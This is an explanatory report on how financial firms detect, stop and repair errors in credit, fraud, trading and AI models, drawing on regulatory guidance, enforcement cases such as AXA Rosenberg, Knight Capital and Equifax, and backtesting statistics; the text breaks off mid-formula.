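# Detecting and correcting AI errors in financial services, and whether explanations help

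## Models in finance and what counts as an error

A financial model is a quantitative method that turns data about a customer, a payment or a portfolio into an estimate, a score or a decision. Lenders have relied on credit scores for decades. Banks and asset managers now also use models to screen payments for fraud, measure how much a trading desk could lose, pick investments and answer customers' questions. Some models are formulas short enough to work out by hand. Others are machine-learning systems, whose rules a computer finds by searching past cases, or generative systems, which produce text. All of them are sometimes wrong. Once a model is in production, meaning in use on real customers, trades or accounts, its mistakes usually cost somebody money, and the amount depends on how soon the firm notices and how fast it can stop and repair the model. Many people in the industry believe that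 mistakes are easier to catch in models whose workings a person can inspect. Testing that belief requires a clear definition of a mistake, and the obvious definitions have flaws.

### What the models produce and who acts on it

In credit scoring, a lender enters an applicant's income, debts and repayment history into a model, which returns a probability of default, the chance that the applicant will fail to repay. Software compares this probability with a cut-off. It usually approves or rejects clear cases automatically, and a human underwriter reviews those near the cut-off. The lender often uses the same probability to set the interest rate and credit limit, so a small error can hurt borrowers it accepts as well as those it rejects.

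Fraud screening works on the same principle but much faster. The model scores each card payment or transfer while the customer waits, the payment system blocks or holds any that score above a threshold, and an analyst reviews the alerts afterwards. The model can make two kinds of error: missing a fraud, so that the bank or the victim loses money, or flagging an honest customer's payment, which is then blocked or delayed.

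Market-risk models estimate the risk of a whole portfolio. The best-known measure is value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days, such as one in a hundred. Risk managers compare it with the trading desk's limit. If the estimate is too low, the desk carries more risk than anyone agreed to, with no visible sign for a while. In investment selection, models forecast returns or rank securities, and a portfolio manager or trading program buys and sells based on the output. These forecasts are so noisy that even a good model may be right only slightly more than half the time, which makes it hard to tell whether a model that performs poorly is faulty or unlucky.

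Customer service differs from the other uses of models in finance. A chatbot produces text, and the customer who acts on it asked because they did not know the answer. The errors that worry regulators here are mundane. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, singled out false statements about fees, rates, account status and policies.

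### How much of this firms have automated

The fullest recent figures come from a UK survey run jointly by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat their customers. The fourth edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), was published on 26 October 2026. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI, compared with 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The editions are not strictly comparable because both the mix of respondents and the questions changed, and the results describe the firms that took part rather than the whole sector, as Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes. A separate global survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance produced a similar figure, with more than 80% of firms adopting AI to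 some degree, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026).

Using AI and letting it decide are different things. The previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), drew on 118 firms and found some degree of automated decision-making in 55% of their AI use cases, but fully autonomous decision-making in only 2%. In 2026 the regulators asked about agents, AI systems that can carry out tasks and take actions as well as produce answers. Among the 105 firms that completed the full survey, DIGIT gives these shares:

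| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Execute actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and execute actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

The two figures of 2% do not show that use stayed flat, because the 2024 figure is a share of use cases and the 2026 figure is a share of firms. A firm is included in the 2026 figure even if it has only one such agent among hundreds of systems. The newer survey does show where firms hold back. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to in the coming year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes. For automated customer communications, the share was 16%, or 34% with plans included.

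The types of model in use have also changed. In 2024 the most common was gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees, with 32% of use cases. Foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind most generative AI, made up 17%. By 2026 generative AI accounted for 56% of all reported systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). These shares don't measure how important each system is, however. Operations and IT was the largest area of use in both the 2024 and 2026 surveys, and in 2024 firms rated 71% of their foundation-model uses as low in materiality, the regulators' term for a system's importance. The models that approve loans and stop payments may well be mostly older types. These fail in different ways from a chatbot, so a firm that checks both needs more than one method.

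### A definition of error

A firm deciding whether to switch off a model needs a better definition of error than a programmer or a trader might use. A programmer might call an output wrong when the code departs from its specification, which misses cases where the specification itself is bad. If the firm instead counted every output that lost money as an error, as a trader might, it would include sound forecasts that were unlucky.

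A better definition ties the error to the job the output is doing. An output is in error when it misses the standard that its use sets, by more than the firm tolerates, given the facts at the time the model produced it. The standard depends on the kind of output:

- For a statement of fact, such as a fee or a balance, it is the fact.
- For a probability, it is a frequency. A default risk of 5% is right if about 5% of the borrowers who truly fit that description go on to default.
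- For a decision, it is whatever the firm's own policy and the law require on the true facts of the case.

The tolerance matters because every model simplifies, and a very small error in an estimate is no reason to act. US bank regulators apply the same idea in their current guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, under which material errors and persistent deviations beyond the bank's own thresholds trigger repair. A lax threshold therefore leaves errors uncounted, so someone other than the model's owner should have a say in setting it.

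### Error and bad luck

When a borrower with a predicted default risk of 5% defaults, the default alone does not show that the model erred. If the model's predictions are accurate, about one in twenty borrowers with that score will default.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 such borrowers default. If the model was right and the borrowers defaulted independently of one another, the number of defaults would follow a binomial distribution with a mean of 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 and a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 6.9. A count of 100 is more than seven standard deviations above the mean, and chance alone would produce a count that high roughly once in ten billion tries. But twice the predicted rate in a group of 20 borrowers is very weak evidence that the model is wrong, because the model predicts one default, and two or more would occur about 26% of the time even if the model were perfect.

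Borrowers' defaults are not fully independent, because a recession or a factory closure hits many borrowers at once, and even a small correlation weakens the case against the model considerably. If the correlation between any two borrowers' defaults is 0.01, the variance of the count grows about elevenfold and the standard deviation rises to roughly 23. The 100 defaults are then a little over two standard deviations above the expected number, which is good reason to suspect the model, but the probability is nowhere near as low as one in ten billion. After a bad year, much of the argument inside a bank is about whether the model was wrong or whether it was right for an ordinary year and the year was unusual. The answer depends partly on what the 5% was supposed to mean. If it was a long-run average, it may still be correct after one terrible year, but it may be wrong if it was a forecast for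 that particular year, made when the downturn was already visible.

Even overwhelming evidence of this kind shows only that the outputs were wrong as a group, not which of the 1,000 borrowers had the wrong number or why. A lender may also approve someone based on a false income figure and, by luck, receive every payment on time. The score was still wrong, and the next applicant with the same flaw in the file may default.

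### Four sources of error

A lender with one default model can misjudge an applicant and make the same bad loan in four different ways.

The input data may be false. For example, a credit bureau may have mixed another person's missed payments into the applicant's file, and the model weighed them as it should. The error may affect one customer or everyone whose data came through the same faulty feed. The fix is to correct the record and run the case again.

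The implementation may be faulty. For example, developers may design a model for annual income, but the production code passes it monthly income, so every applicant appears to earn one-twelfth of their actual income. The data and the design are both correct, and reading the design documents will not reveal the error because it is only in the running software.

A model's decision logic can also be wrong from the start or become outdated. For example, a model built when interest rates were low may give too little weight to variable-rate debt once rates rise. The inputs and code are still correct, but the relationship between debt and default has changed, which statisticians call concept drift. The firm then has to recalibrate the model's probabilities or build a new model.

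An error may also come from using a sound model for the wrong purpose. For example, a lender might take a score that works well for credit cards and apply it to small-business loans, where people default for other reasons. The remedy is to stop using the model for those loans, since the model itself doesn't need fixing. The Federal Reserve and other regulators warn that even a sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk when people misapply it, and they advise extra analysis whenever a bank extends a model beyond its original purpose.

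These sources of error can overlap. If a data supplier switches from annual to monthly figures without notice, one team will blame the data and another the code that failed to check them. The distinction is still useful because each source leaves different traces. A coding mistake tends to show up on the day of a release, while a weakening relation between debt and default emerges over months. Someone who examines only the model's logic, however clearly it is explained, may miss a false input or a misuse of the model.

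### An accurate score that breaks the law

Suppose the law forbids a lender to take ethnicity into account, directly or through a proxy, and the lender's model uses a detail of the applicant's address that acts as a proxy for ethnicity. The model's scores are accurate, in that 5% of the borrowers given a 5% chance of default do default, in every group and every year. Do these scores count as errors?

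The bank has to handle this case like any other error, by finding the affected customers, putting things right for them and changing the model. Classing it as a compliance matter instead would keep the definition of "error" simpler, since data alone could then settle whether an output is wrong. But a bank that leaves the case out of its definition will also tend to leave it out of its checks.

By the definition above, the estimate is right but the decision is wrong, because the standard for a decision includes the law. Where the fault lies depends on what the score was built for. If the developers built it for approving loans, the decision logic was bad from the start. If they built it to forecast total losses across a portfolio, where the same input may be lawful, and a manager later used it to reject applicants, the manager misused a sound model. According to Legal 500, the OCC held in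 its 2026 framework for bank examiners that AI does not change a bank's underlying legal obligations.

Comparing predictions with defaults will never expose this sort of error, because the predictions are good. Removing the stand-in may even make the score less accurate, so that the corrected model does worse than the original on the usual tests. Courts decide whether a particular input is an unlawful stand-in, and their answers differ between countries, and a bank may not know for years whether it had an error at all.

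### Who checks the models

Banks divide the work of keeping models in order, which they call model risk management, among people with different interests. Developers build and document the model, and test it on cases held back during development and on data from a later period than the training data. Validators, ideally people with no stake in the model, then review its assumptions, data and results and look for its limits. Internal auditors check whether the developers and validators did their jobs, without repeating the work, and whether the bank follows its own policies.

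The Federal Reserve and its partners say validators should provide "effective challenge", which requires expertise, independence, and enough standing in the organisation to force a change. Standing is probably the hardest of these to get. Without it, a validator may find a fault in a profitable model but be unable to get it corrected.

Validation generally comes before a model's first use. If an urgent business need, for instance, means a bank cannot wait, the regulators suggest that it tell users about the model's limits and restrict its use or monitor it more closely in the meantime. British firms look weaker at monitoring models after launch. While 94% of those that completed the 2026 survey had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and around half reported periodic reviews, according to DIGIT. In 2024, 88% of firms using AI told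 the Bank of England that they monitored their models' performance using accuracy and similar measures. Both figures can be true because the questions differ, and a firm may measure accuracy without reviewing it on a schedule.

Third-party systems add to the difficulty. They made up 39% of the AI systems in the 2026 survey and 53% of those that firms considered highly material. Lewis Silkin reported that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems built in-house, compared with 24% for third-party systems. For the latter, most relied on the vendor's assurances and the contract. A contract gives a firm little help in noticing errors, though it can settle who pays for them.

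According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, the FCA found that some firms it worked with had started using AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them, and that when risks emerged, nobody had a clear way to raise concerns or challenge a decision.

### The US guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three federal bank regulators (the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation) issued new guidance on model risk, known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 26-2. It replaces SR 11-7, which had shaped this field since 2011, and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) lists some older papers that the agency withdrew at the same time, including a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring.

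SR 26-2 defines a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to input data and produces quantitative estimates. This is narrower than the everyday meaning of the word. It excludes simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet sum, and software that follows fixed rules not based on such theories. For example, a bank that blocks every large transfer to a new payee is using a rule, not a model, even though the rule can stop a legitimate house purchase.

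Its most important terms for finding errors are outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what then happened, and includes backtests, which compare past predictions with later results. Ongoing monitoring checks more broadly whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients, data or markets have changed. If it does not, the bank may add an overlay, which is a documented adjustment to the output, or adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. How often to check depends on the model, the available data and materiality, which combines the amount of business that depends on the model with the importance of the model's purpose. The regulators do not specify an interval for checks or a deadline for repairs.

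The regulators expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. It may still be relevant to a smaller bank that has many models, complicated ones, or business outside ordinary community banking. Mondaq's *Validating Models Under SR 26-2* argues that what a bank uses its models for matters more in practice than its size. The guidance is not binding, and the regulators say they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. A footnote adds that they may still act if poor management of models leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe or unsound practices.

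Generative and agentic AI are out of scope because the regulators consider them too new and too quick to change. Banks are to work out suitable controls for them under their general risk management, and the three agencies said they would request information on banks' use of AI. The OCC acted first, publishing a framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), on 4 November 2026. The title is the term US agencies now use for AI. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* points out that the framework creates no new requirements for banks. Its main principle is that controls should increase with the consequences of a failure, not the sophistication of the technology. The OCC (2026) observes that a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be a greater risk than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. The April definition of a model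 would probably exclude that simple agent.

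## How past errors came to light, and how long they lasted

An error in a live model goes through three periods, and their lengths largely determine how much it costs. Time to detection runs from the first wrong output until someone at the firm notices a problem. Time to stopping runs from detection until wrong outputs no longer reach customers, trades or accounts. The firm may stop them by fixing the model or by switching to a fallback (a simpler model, rule or manual process that takes over in the meantime). Time to repair runs from the stop until the model works properly again and the firm has corrected the affected records and decisions.

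New wrong decisions go out only until the stop, so a rough estimate of the harm is:

harm ≈ decisions per day × share that are wrong × average cost of a wrong decision × (days to detection + days to stopping)

Suppose a lender makes 2,000 decisions a day, a fault makes 3% of them wrong, and each wrong decision costs someone $400. The fault then costs $24,000 a day. If the lender takes 60 days to notice the fault and another 5 to stop it, the total is $1.56 million. Halving the time to notice it would save $720,000, while halving the time to stop it would save $60,000. For a trading firm whose staff notice a fault within minutes, nearly all of the savings would come from stopping it faster.

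The estimate leaves out harm that continues after an error is corrected. A borrower who got an expensive loan because of a wrong score keeps paying for it after the lender corrects the score, and the harm grows until the loan is fixed too. The estimate also treats every day as equally costly, which is rarely true in markets.

### A unit error in an investment model

AXA Rosenberg managed institutions' money with a model that chose stocks largely without human involvement. One part of the model rated companies by their earnings and valuation, another estimated risk, and a program called the optimizer weighed the two and recommended a portfolio. In April 2007 the group began using a new risk model, and two programmers wrote the code linking it to the optimizer.

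Some parts of the risk model sent figures to the optimizer as decimals and others as percentages. Because of a coding mistake, the optimizer failed to convert some of the decimals, so a risk of 5%, sent as 0.05, would count as 0.05%. The mistake affected the risks that many stocks share because they belong to the same industry or country. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment advisers and brokers, found that the mistake effectively removed one of the model's main controls on risk. The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011), an order against the group's co-founder and chairman.

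Clients complained about poor returns and about holding too much in certain industries, both expected effects of an optimizer that barely counts industry risk. But bad luck can also cause poor returns, and the firm blamed market volatility.

An employee found the fault in June 2009, about 26 months after it began. While working on a replacement for the risk model, he compared the two models' results, saw unexpected differences, and traced them to the missing conversion. Without a second model to compare, he might have had no reason to look for a fault.

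The employee wanted to fix the error immediately. Rosenberg told the staff who knew about it to keep quiet and wait for the release of the new risk model. When the employee asked whether to inform the global chief investment officer, Rosenberg said no. Nobody made a serious estimate of what the error was costing. In late September the investment committee approved changes that fixed the US portfolios, although some members did not know that the changes were meant to correct an error. The firm fixed the other portfolios by early November. That month an employee told the chief executive about the error. Clients learned of it in April 2010, about two weeks after SEC examiners arrived at the firm.

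The error affected more than 600 portfolios and caused losses of about $217 million. The losses almost certainly didn't build up evenly, since the period included the 2008 financial crisis, but if they had, the three-month delay in fixing the US portfolios would account for a little over $20 million. Most of the damage had probably happened before anyone knew about the error. Three of the group's firms later agreed to pay clients the $217 million, pay a $25 million penalty, and hire an independent consultant, according to PLANADVISER's *SEC Charges AXA Rosenberg Units with Securities Fraud*. Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and accepted a bar from the industry, without admitting or denying the findings.

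The error at AXA Rosenberg began in the model's code and lasted longer because people who knew about it concealed it. The firm's structure made both problems worse, because only Rosenberg and a small circle of trusted staff had full access to the code. The people best placed to find a mistake worked under Rosenberg, who wanted to hide it. Robert Khuzami, then the SEC's enforcement director, said that quantitative managers often keep their models away from compliance and risk staff to protect trade secrets, according to Finextra's *Axa Rosenberg pays 242m over quant coding cock-up and cover-up*.

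### Weaknesses that firms already knew about

Two Sigma, another quantitative investment manager, settled with the SEC in January 2025. By March 2019, its employees had recognised that some of its investment models had weaknesses that could hurt clients' returns, but the firm did not address them until August 2023. In the meantime, one employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models, which led the firm to make investments it otherwise would not have made. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties. The changes were possible because the employee had too much access to the models and managers did not restrict it. Someone studying an altered model could have understood how it worked without learning that nobody had approved its settings.

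The largest recent case involves a much simpler system. In October 2026 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that enforces the law against money laundering, fined Bank of America $1.2 billion. Banks must report suspicious activity to the government, and they use software to select customers for investigation. Bank of America's software, called Event Processor, gave points to each alert and generally opened a case only when a customer's alerts totalled 20 points within 13 months. Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026) reports that staff had originally set that threshold by judgement, and that some high-risk factors earned only a single point.

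The bank's own tests repeatedly exposed the problem. When staff examined groups of alerts scoring just under 20 points, between 38% and 45% of them warranted a report to the government. A well-placed threshold would leave far fewer such cases just below it. Yet when the bank recalibrated the system in 2021, it lowered the risk weights overall, and staff said the aim was to reduce the case load. In 2023 the bank's head of financial crimes had a manager repeat a test that had gone badly, and the second version concluded that the system was working as intended.

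Cost is the most likely reason the bank took so long to lower the threshold. When it did so in December 2023, it expected investigations to double and thought it would need about 750 more staff. A review of past alerts then found nearly 8,900 missed reports covering almost $4 billion of activity. The bank admitted to wilful violations from January 2018 to July 2025.

FinCEN fined the bank not only for the threshold but also for late reports, poor checks on foreign banks' accounts and other failings. IBTimes UK's *Bank of America Faces Massive Penalties* explains that another regulator, the OCC, imposed $750 million, which FinCEN credited against its own penalty, so the two sums should not be added together. Lowering the threshold did not end the bank's problems. In December 2024 the OCC (2024) listed "transaction monitoring and models" among the bank's unsafe or unsound practices, and more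 than a year later it found that suspicious activity was still not reaching investigators.

As described, Event Processor used a table of points rather than machine learning, and a manager could have understood the whole scheme in a few minutes. The error was in its logic, the part of a model that explanations are supposed to reveal. Staff could see the logic and had test results showing it was wrong, but no manager was willing to pay for the extra investigations.

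Bank of America's brokerage arm, Merrill Lynch, had a similar but smaller problem. In June 2026 it agreed to pay $7.5 million after failing to file hundreds of reports over more than four years, according to InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine* (2026). It had known about a flaw in its monitoring software for years without fixing it.

### Three weeks of wrong credit scores

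Equifax keeps credit records on most American adults and sells reports and scores to lenders. On 17 March 2022 it changed the code on a server that calculates scores. Some inputs to a credit score depend on the current date, because they describe a borrower's history as of that day, but after the change certain models used a fixed date instead. Equifax had put test code into a live system, according to *In the Matter of Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC* (2025) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance.

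The scoring formulas, such as the widely used FICO ones, were sound, but Equifax fed them wrong values. It also sold some of those values directly to customers, whose own models may have produced wrong scores as a result. The fault was a coding error at Equifax but a data error at the lenders, so a lender that checked only its own model would have missed it.

Consumers had little chance of spotting the problem either. An Equifax spokesperson said that the information in credit reports did not change, according to National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores*. A borrower could have checked their report and found no errors while a lender saw a score that was too low.

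Unexpected score values pointed to the fault, and Equifax opened an investigation on 22 March, five days after the change. It partly fixed the fault on 6 April and fully fixed it on 8 April. These dates come from a settlement with Pennsylvania, the state Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024), which does not record who first noticed the problem.

The error was detected quickly, but stopping it took 17 days. Over the 22 days it lasted, more than 600,000 people had scores at least 10 points too low. If these cases were spread evenly, about 27,000 people were affected each day, and more than three-quarters of the total were affected after the investigation began. Even a firm that monitors its scores closely can therefore do most of the damage while it looks for the cause. The settlement gives no reason for the 17-day delay.

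Repair took far longer. Equifax told lenders and insurers about the problem by the summer of 2022 and offered to reimburse them for correcting customers' terms, and dozens accepted. Pennsylvania, where about 51,000 people had lower scores, required the company to honour claims from lenders there until the end of 2024 and to review code that might lower credit scores before releasing it. Equifax also paid Pennsylvania $485,000 and New York $725,000. The CFPB fined the company $15 million, mainly for how it handled consumers' disputes about their records. The CFPB found that thousands of borrowers may have received worse credit terms, but nobody has published borrowers' total losses.

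Errors may remain in consumers' files after the code that caused them is fixed. In March 2022, a second Equifax coding mistake duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 consumers' files. Equifax fixed the code on 12 April but did not finish deleting the duplicates until at least November, roughly seven months later. While deleting them, staff found another 10,000 duplicates that the company's systems had created since at least January 2020, so some may have gone unnoticed for more than two years.

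### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. The program that failed there on 1 August 2012 was ordinary trading software, not a model. It split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. The case is an extreme example of how an error can develop too fast for people to stop it in time, even when they see it almost immediately.

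The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault back nine years. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. Power Peg had used a counter to stop sending small orders once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 programmers moved the counter elsewhere without retesting Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that reused a switch that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the new code, and nobody checked the work.

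When the market opened, the switch turned on the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. With no working counter, Power Peg kept sending orders. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million on the resulting positions, an average of about $10 million for each minute of trading, compared with roughly $240,000 a day at AXA Rosenberg.

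Knight had a warning before trading began. Starting at 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the program and the error, "Power Peg disabled". Staff generally did not read such messages because Knight had not designed them as alerts. Anyone who read and understood the first e-mail would have had nearly an hour and a half to act before the market opened at 9:30.

Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in one account as the market opened. That account held trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the position came from. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The screen for monitoring positions did not display the limits or sound an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

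Knight had no written procedure for such an emergency, so its technicians tried to diagnose the fault while the program was still trading. They then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too and made matters worse. Undoing a recent change is a natural response to a sudden fault, and it might well have worked at Equifax, but Knight's staff guessed wrong about which change to undo.

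Knight paid a $12 million penalty and agreed to have an independent consultant review its controls, according to NYU SEED's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*. The SEC found that a simple double-check of the release could have prevented the episode.

### Comparing the cases

| Firm | Where the fault lay | What gave it away | Time to detection | Time to stopping | Time to repair | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
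| AXA Rosenberg | Code, then people who knew | Results differed from a new model's | 26 months | 3 to 4 months | Over a year, until the deal to repay clients | $217 million |
| Two Sigma | People: unauthorised changes and open access | Staff recognised the weaknesses by March 2019 | Date of first wrong output unclear | Over 4 years from recognising the weaknesses | Less than 18 months, including repayments | $165 million repaid |
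| Bank of America | Logic, then people who knew | Internal tests just below the threshold | Undated | Years, until December 2023 | Problems continued after the change | Nearly 8,900 missed reports |
| Equifax (scores) | Code, which spoiled the data | Unexpected score values | 5 days or less | 17 days | Over 2 years, while lenders could claim | Over 600,000 scores at least 10 points too low |
| Knight Capital | Code and its release | A growing position | Minutes | About 45 minutes | Undated | Over $460 million |

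At AXA Rosenberg, Two Sigma and Bank of America, people inside the firm knew about a problem and let it continue. Detecting the problems sooner would have helped clients, or the investigators waiting for reports, only if someone had also been able to force a correction. US regulators want validators to have that authority, and these cases suggest that it matters as much as their technical skill.

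Understanding individual outputs also played little part in exposing the errors. Staff compared one model with another, noticed that scores as a group looked odd, or tested cases on the wrong side of a threshold. Where clients could see poor results, as AXA Rosenberg's could, the results were too ambiguous to show whether there was an error. Only Bank of America's fault was in the rules a working system used to make decisions, and those rules were already easy to read.

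### Why public cases are a poor sample

Firms seldom publish errors that they catch early. If an analyst notices a strange score on the morning of a release and reverses the change by lunchtime, no regulator issues an order about it. Public cases therefore over-represent large, long-lasting and concealed errors.

Outsiders might never have heard of an earlier loss at Knight if the disaster of August 2012 had not followed. In October 2011, after a weekend test of the firm's emergency systems, one of its trading desks kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. In 2013 the SEC described this as one of several earlier chances for Knight to review its controls, and said the firm had responded by fixing only the immediate problem.

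Enforcement cases are also more likely to involve misconduct. The SEC punished Rosenberg for concealing an error, so its case is weak evidence of how often staff at other firms hide their mistakes. The record is biased in the opposite direction too, because it omits errors that nobody has noticed, some of which may have lasted longer than any in the table. With these gaps, nobody can use the five firms to calculate how often financial models fail or how long a typical error lasts.

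The orders are better evidence of what happened inside each firm and when, because they draw on dated releases, e-mails and meetings. But most are settlements, in which a firm may or may not admit wrongdoing. Bank of America admitted its violations, while Equifax expressly denied any wrongdoing in the Pennsylvania case.

Regulators' orders also arrive late, 14 to 34 months after the firm's main fix in the five cases in the table. At that pace, a chatbot error that a bank corrected in mid-2025 might not appear in an enforcement order until 2028. This delay helps explain why ordinary code and a table of points feature so heavily in the record, even though generative AI makes up most of the AI systems that British firms report. According to Legal 500, the OCC's 2026 framework for examiners already covers what a bank may do after a generative AI system makes an error, including finding every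 affected customer and having someone independently confirm that the bank has put things right.

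## Comparing predictions with what happened

The most direct way to find out whether a model is wrong is to backtest it, which works much the same way for loans, payments and trading losses. The firm stores each prediction on the day the model makes it. When the outcome is known, staff match it to the stored prediction, measure the errors across many cases, and compare the result with a limit they set in advance. If they reran the model on old cases instead, they would be using today's data and code, so a temporary fault like the one at Equifax would not show up.

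People can backtest a model without understanding how it works. The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies say that comparing outputs with outcomes is also a way to assess the expert judgement built into a model. Bank of America's staff had originally used such judgement to set their 20-point threshold. A backtest needs a large number of outcomes, and they have to arrive soon enough for the result to be useful.

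### Counting bad days in trading

Market risk predictions are the easiest to check because the outcome is known the next day. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, introduced what banks call the traffic-light test in *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). The current version is in the committee's *Internal models approach*.

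Each day the bank's model estimates the trading portfolio's value at risk, defined here as the loss that the portfolio should exceed on only 1% of days. If the next day's loss is larger than the estimate, that day counts as an exception. Over 250 trading days, about a year, a correct model should produce 250 × 0.01 = 2.5 exceptions on average.

The bank calculates each day's result in two ways. The actual result includes trades made during the day. The hypothetical result revalues the previous evening's positions at the new prices, as if nobody had traded. Without the hypothetical result, traders who sold early on a bad day could hide that the estimate was too low. The bank counts exceptions both ways and uses the higher count. A day with missing data also counts as an exception, so a bank can't lower its count by leaving out data.

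Up to four exceptions put the model in the green zone, five to nine in amber (formerly called yellow), and ten or more in red. The zone affects how much capital the bank must hold against trading losses. The regulators multiply the model's figure by 1.50 in the green zone, by 1.70 to 1.92 in amber, and by 2.00 in red, where they may also forbid the bank to use the model.

Luck plays a large part in which zone a model lands in. If exceptions are independent, their number follows a binomial distribution. For a model whose loss limit really holds on only 97% of days, the chance of exactly *k* exceptions is C(250, *k*) × 0.03^*k* × 0.97^(250−*k*), where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. The chances of zero to four exceptions are 0.05%, 0.4%, 1.5%, 3.8% and 7.2%, which add up to 12.8%. A model that produces three times as many exceptions as it should therefore stays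 green in about one year out of eight. The table gives the chances for other models, based on probabilities in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

| Days on which the 99% limit really holds | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (correct model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | under 0.1% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
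| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A correct model leaves the green zone about 11% of the time, while one with twice the promised number of exceptions stays in it 44% of the time. Moving the boundary reduces one error but increases the other. If regulators rejected models at seven exceptions instead of five, they would wrongly reject a correct model only 1.4% of the time, but they would accept a model with 97% coverage 37.5% of the time. The Basel Committee cites this trade-off as its reason for the amber zone, where a supervisor asks for more information before acting.

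The test is also slow, even with a new outcome every day. Starting from a clean record, the 97% model would take an average of 5 ÷ 0.03, or about 167 trading days (roughly eight months), to reach its fifth exception. The limit is looser for individual trading desks. A desk loses the right to use its model after more than 12 exceptions in a year, and a desk whose model has 97% coverage would stay within that limit 96% of the time. A second limit, of 30 exceptions to a less extreme loss estimate, may catch some of the desks that pass the first.

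The number of exceptions also does not show their size. A loss slightly above the estimate counts the same as one ten times as large, so risk managers have to look at the individual days too. Banks must already document and explain every exception.

### Ranking power and calibration

A credit model can have good ranking power but poor calibration, or the reverse. Ranking power is how well the model orders borrowers from low to high risk, and calibration is how closely its predicted default probabilities match the default rates that follow.

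The usual measure of ranking power is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". *Validation of internal rating systems and PD estimates* (Tasche, 2006) defines it as the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted a worse score than a randomly chosen borrower who did not, with ties counting as half. A model that scores borrowers at random has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. Many banks instead use the Gini coefficient, which is 2 × AUC − 1, so it is 0 for random scoring and 1 for a perfect model.

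Neither measure uses the probabilities themselves. If a lender halved every predicted probability, the order of the borrowers would stay the same, and so would the AUC. Suppose a lender has three grades of 1,000 borrowers each, and twice as many of them default as the model predicted:

| Grade | Predicted default rate | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 10 | 20 |
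| B | 4% | 40 | 80 |
| C | 10% | 100 | 200 |

The AUC would have been 0.711 if the predictions had been right. With the actual defaults it is 0.722, so the ranking looks slightly better even though every probability that year was half what it should have been. A lender that monitored only the AUC would not notice the problem.

The lender would still lose money. Suppose each loan is $10,000 and the lender loses 60% of it when a borrower defaults. It would have set interest rates to cover $900,000 of losses but would lose $1.8 million. If it refused anyone with a predicted default risk above 5%, it would have accepted all of grade B, whose real risk was 8%.

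### Testing one grade

To test calibration, a bank takes the borrowers in one grade and asks whether the number of defaults is too high to be bad luck. This is the binomial reasoning from the example of 1,000 borrowers with a 5% risk, turned into a rule. With *n* borrowers and a predicted default rate of PD, the grade fails at the usual 5% level if its actual default rate reaches about

PD + 1.645 × √(PD × (1 − PD) ÷ *n*)

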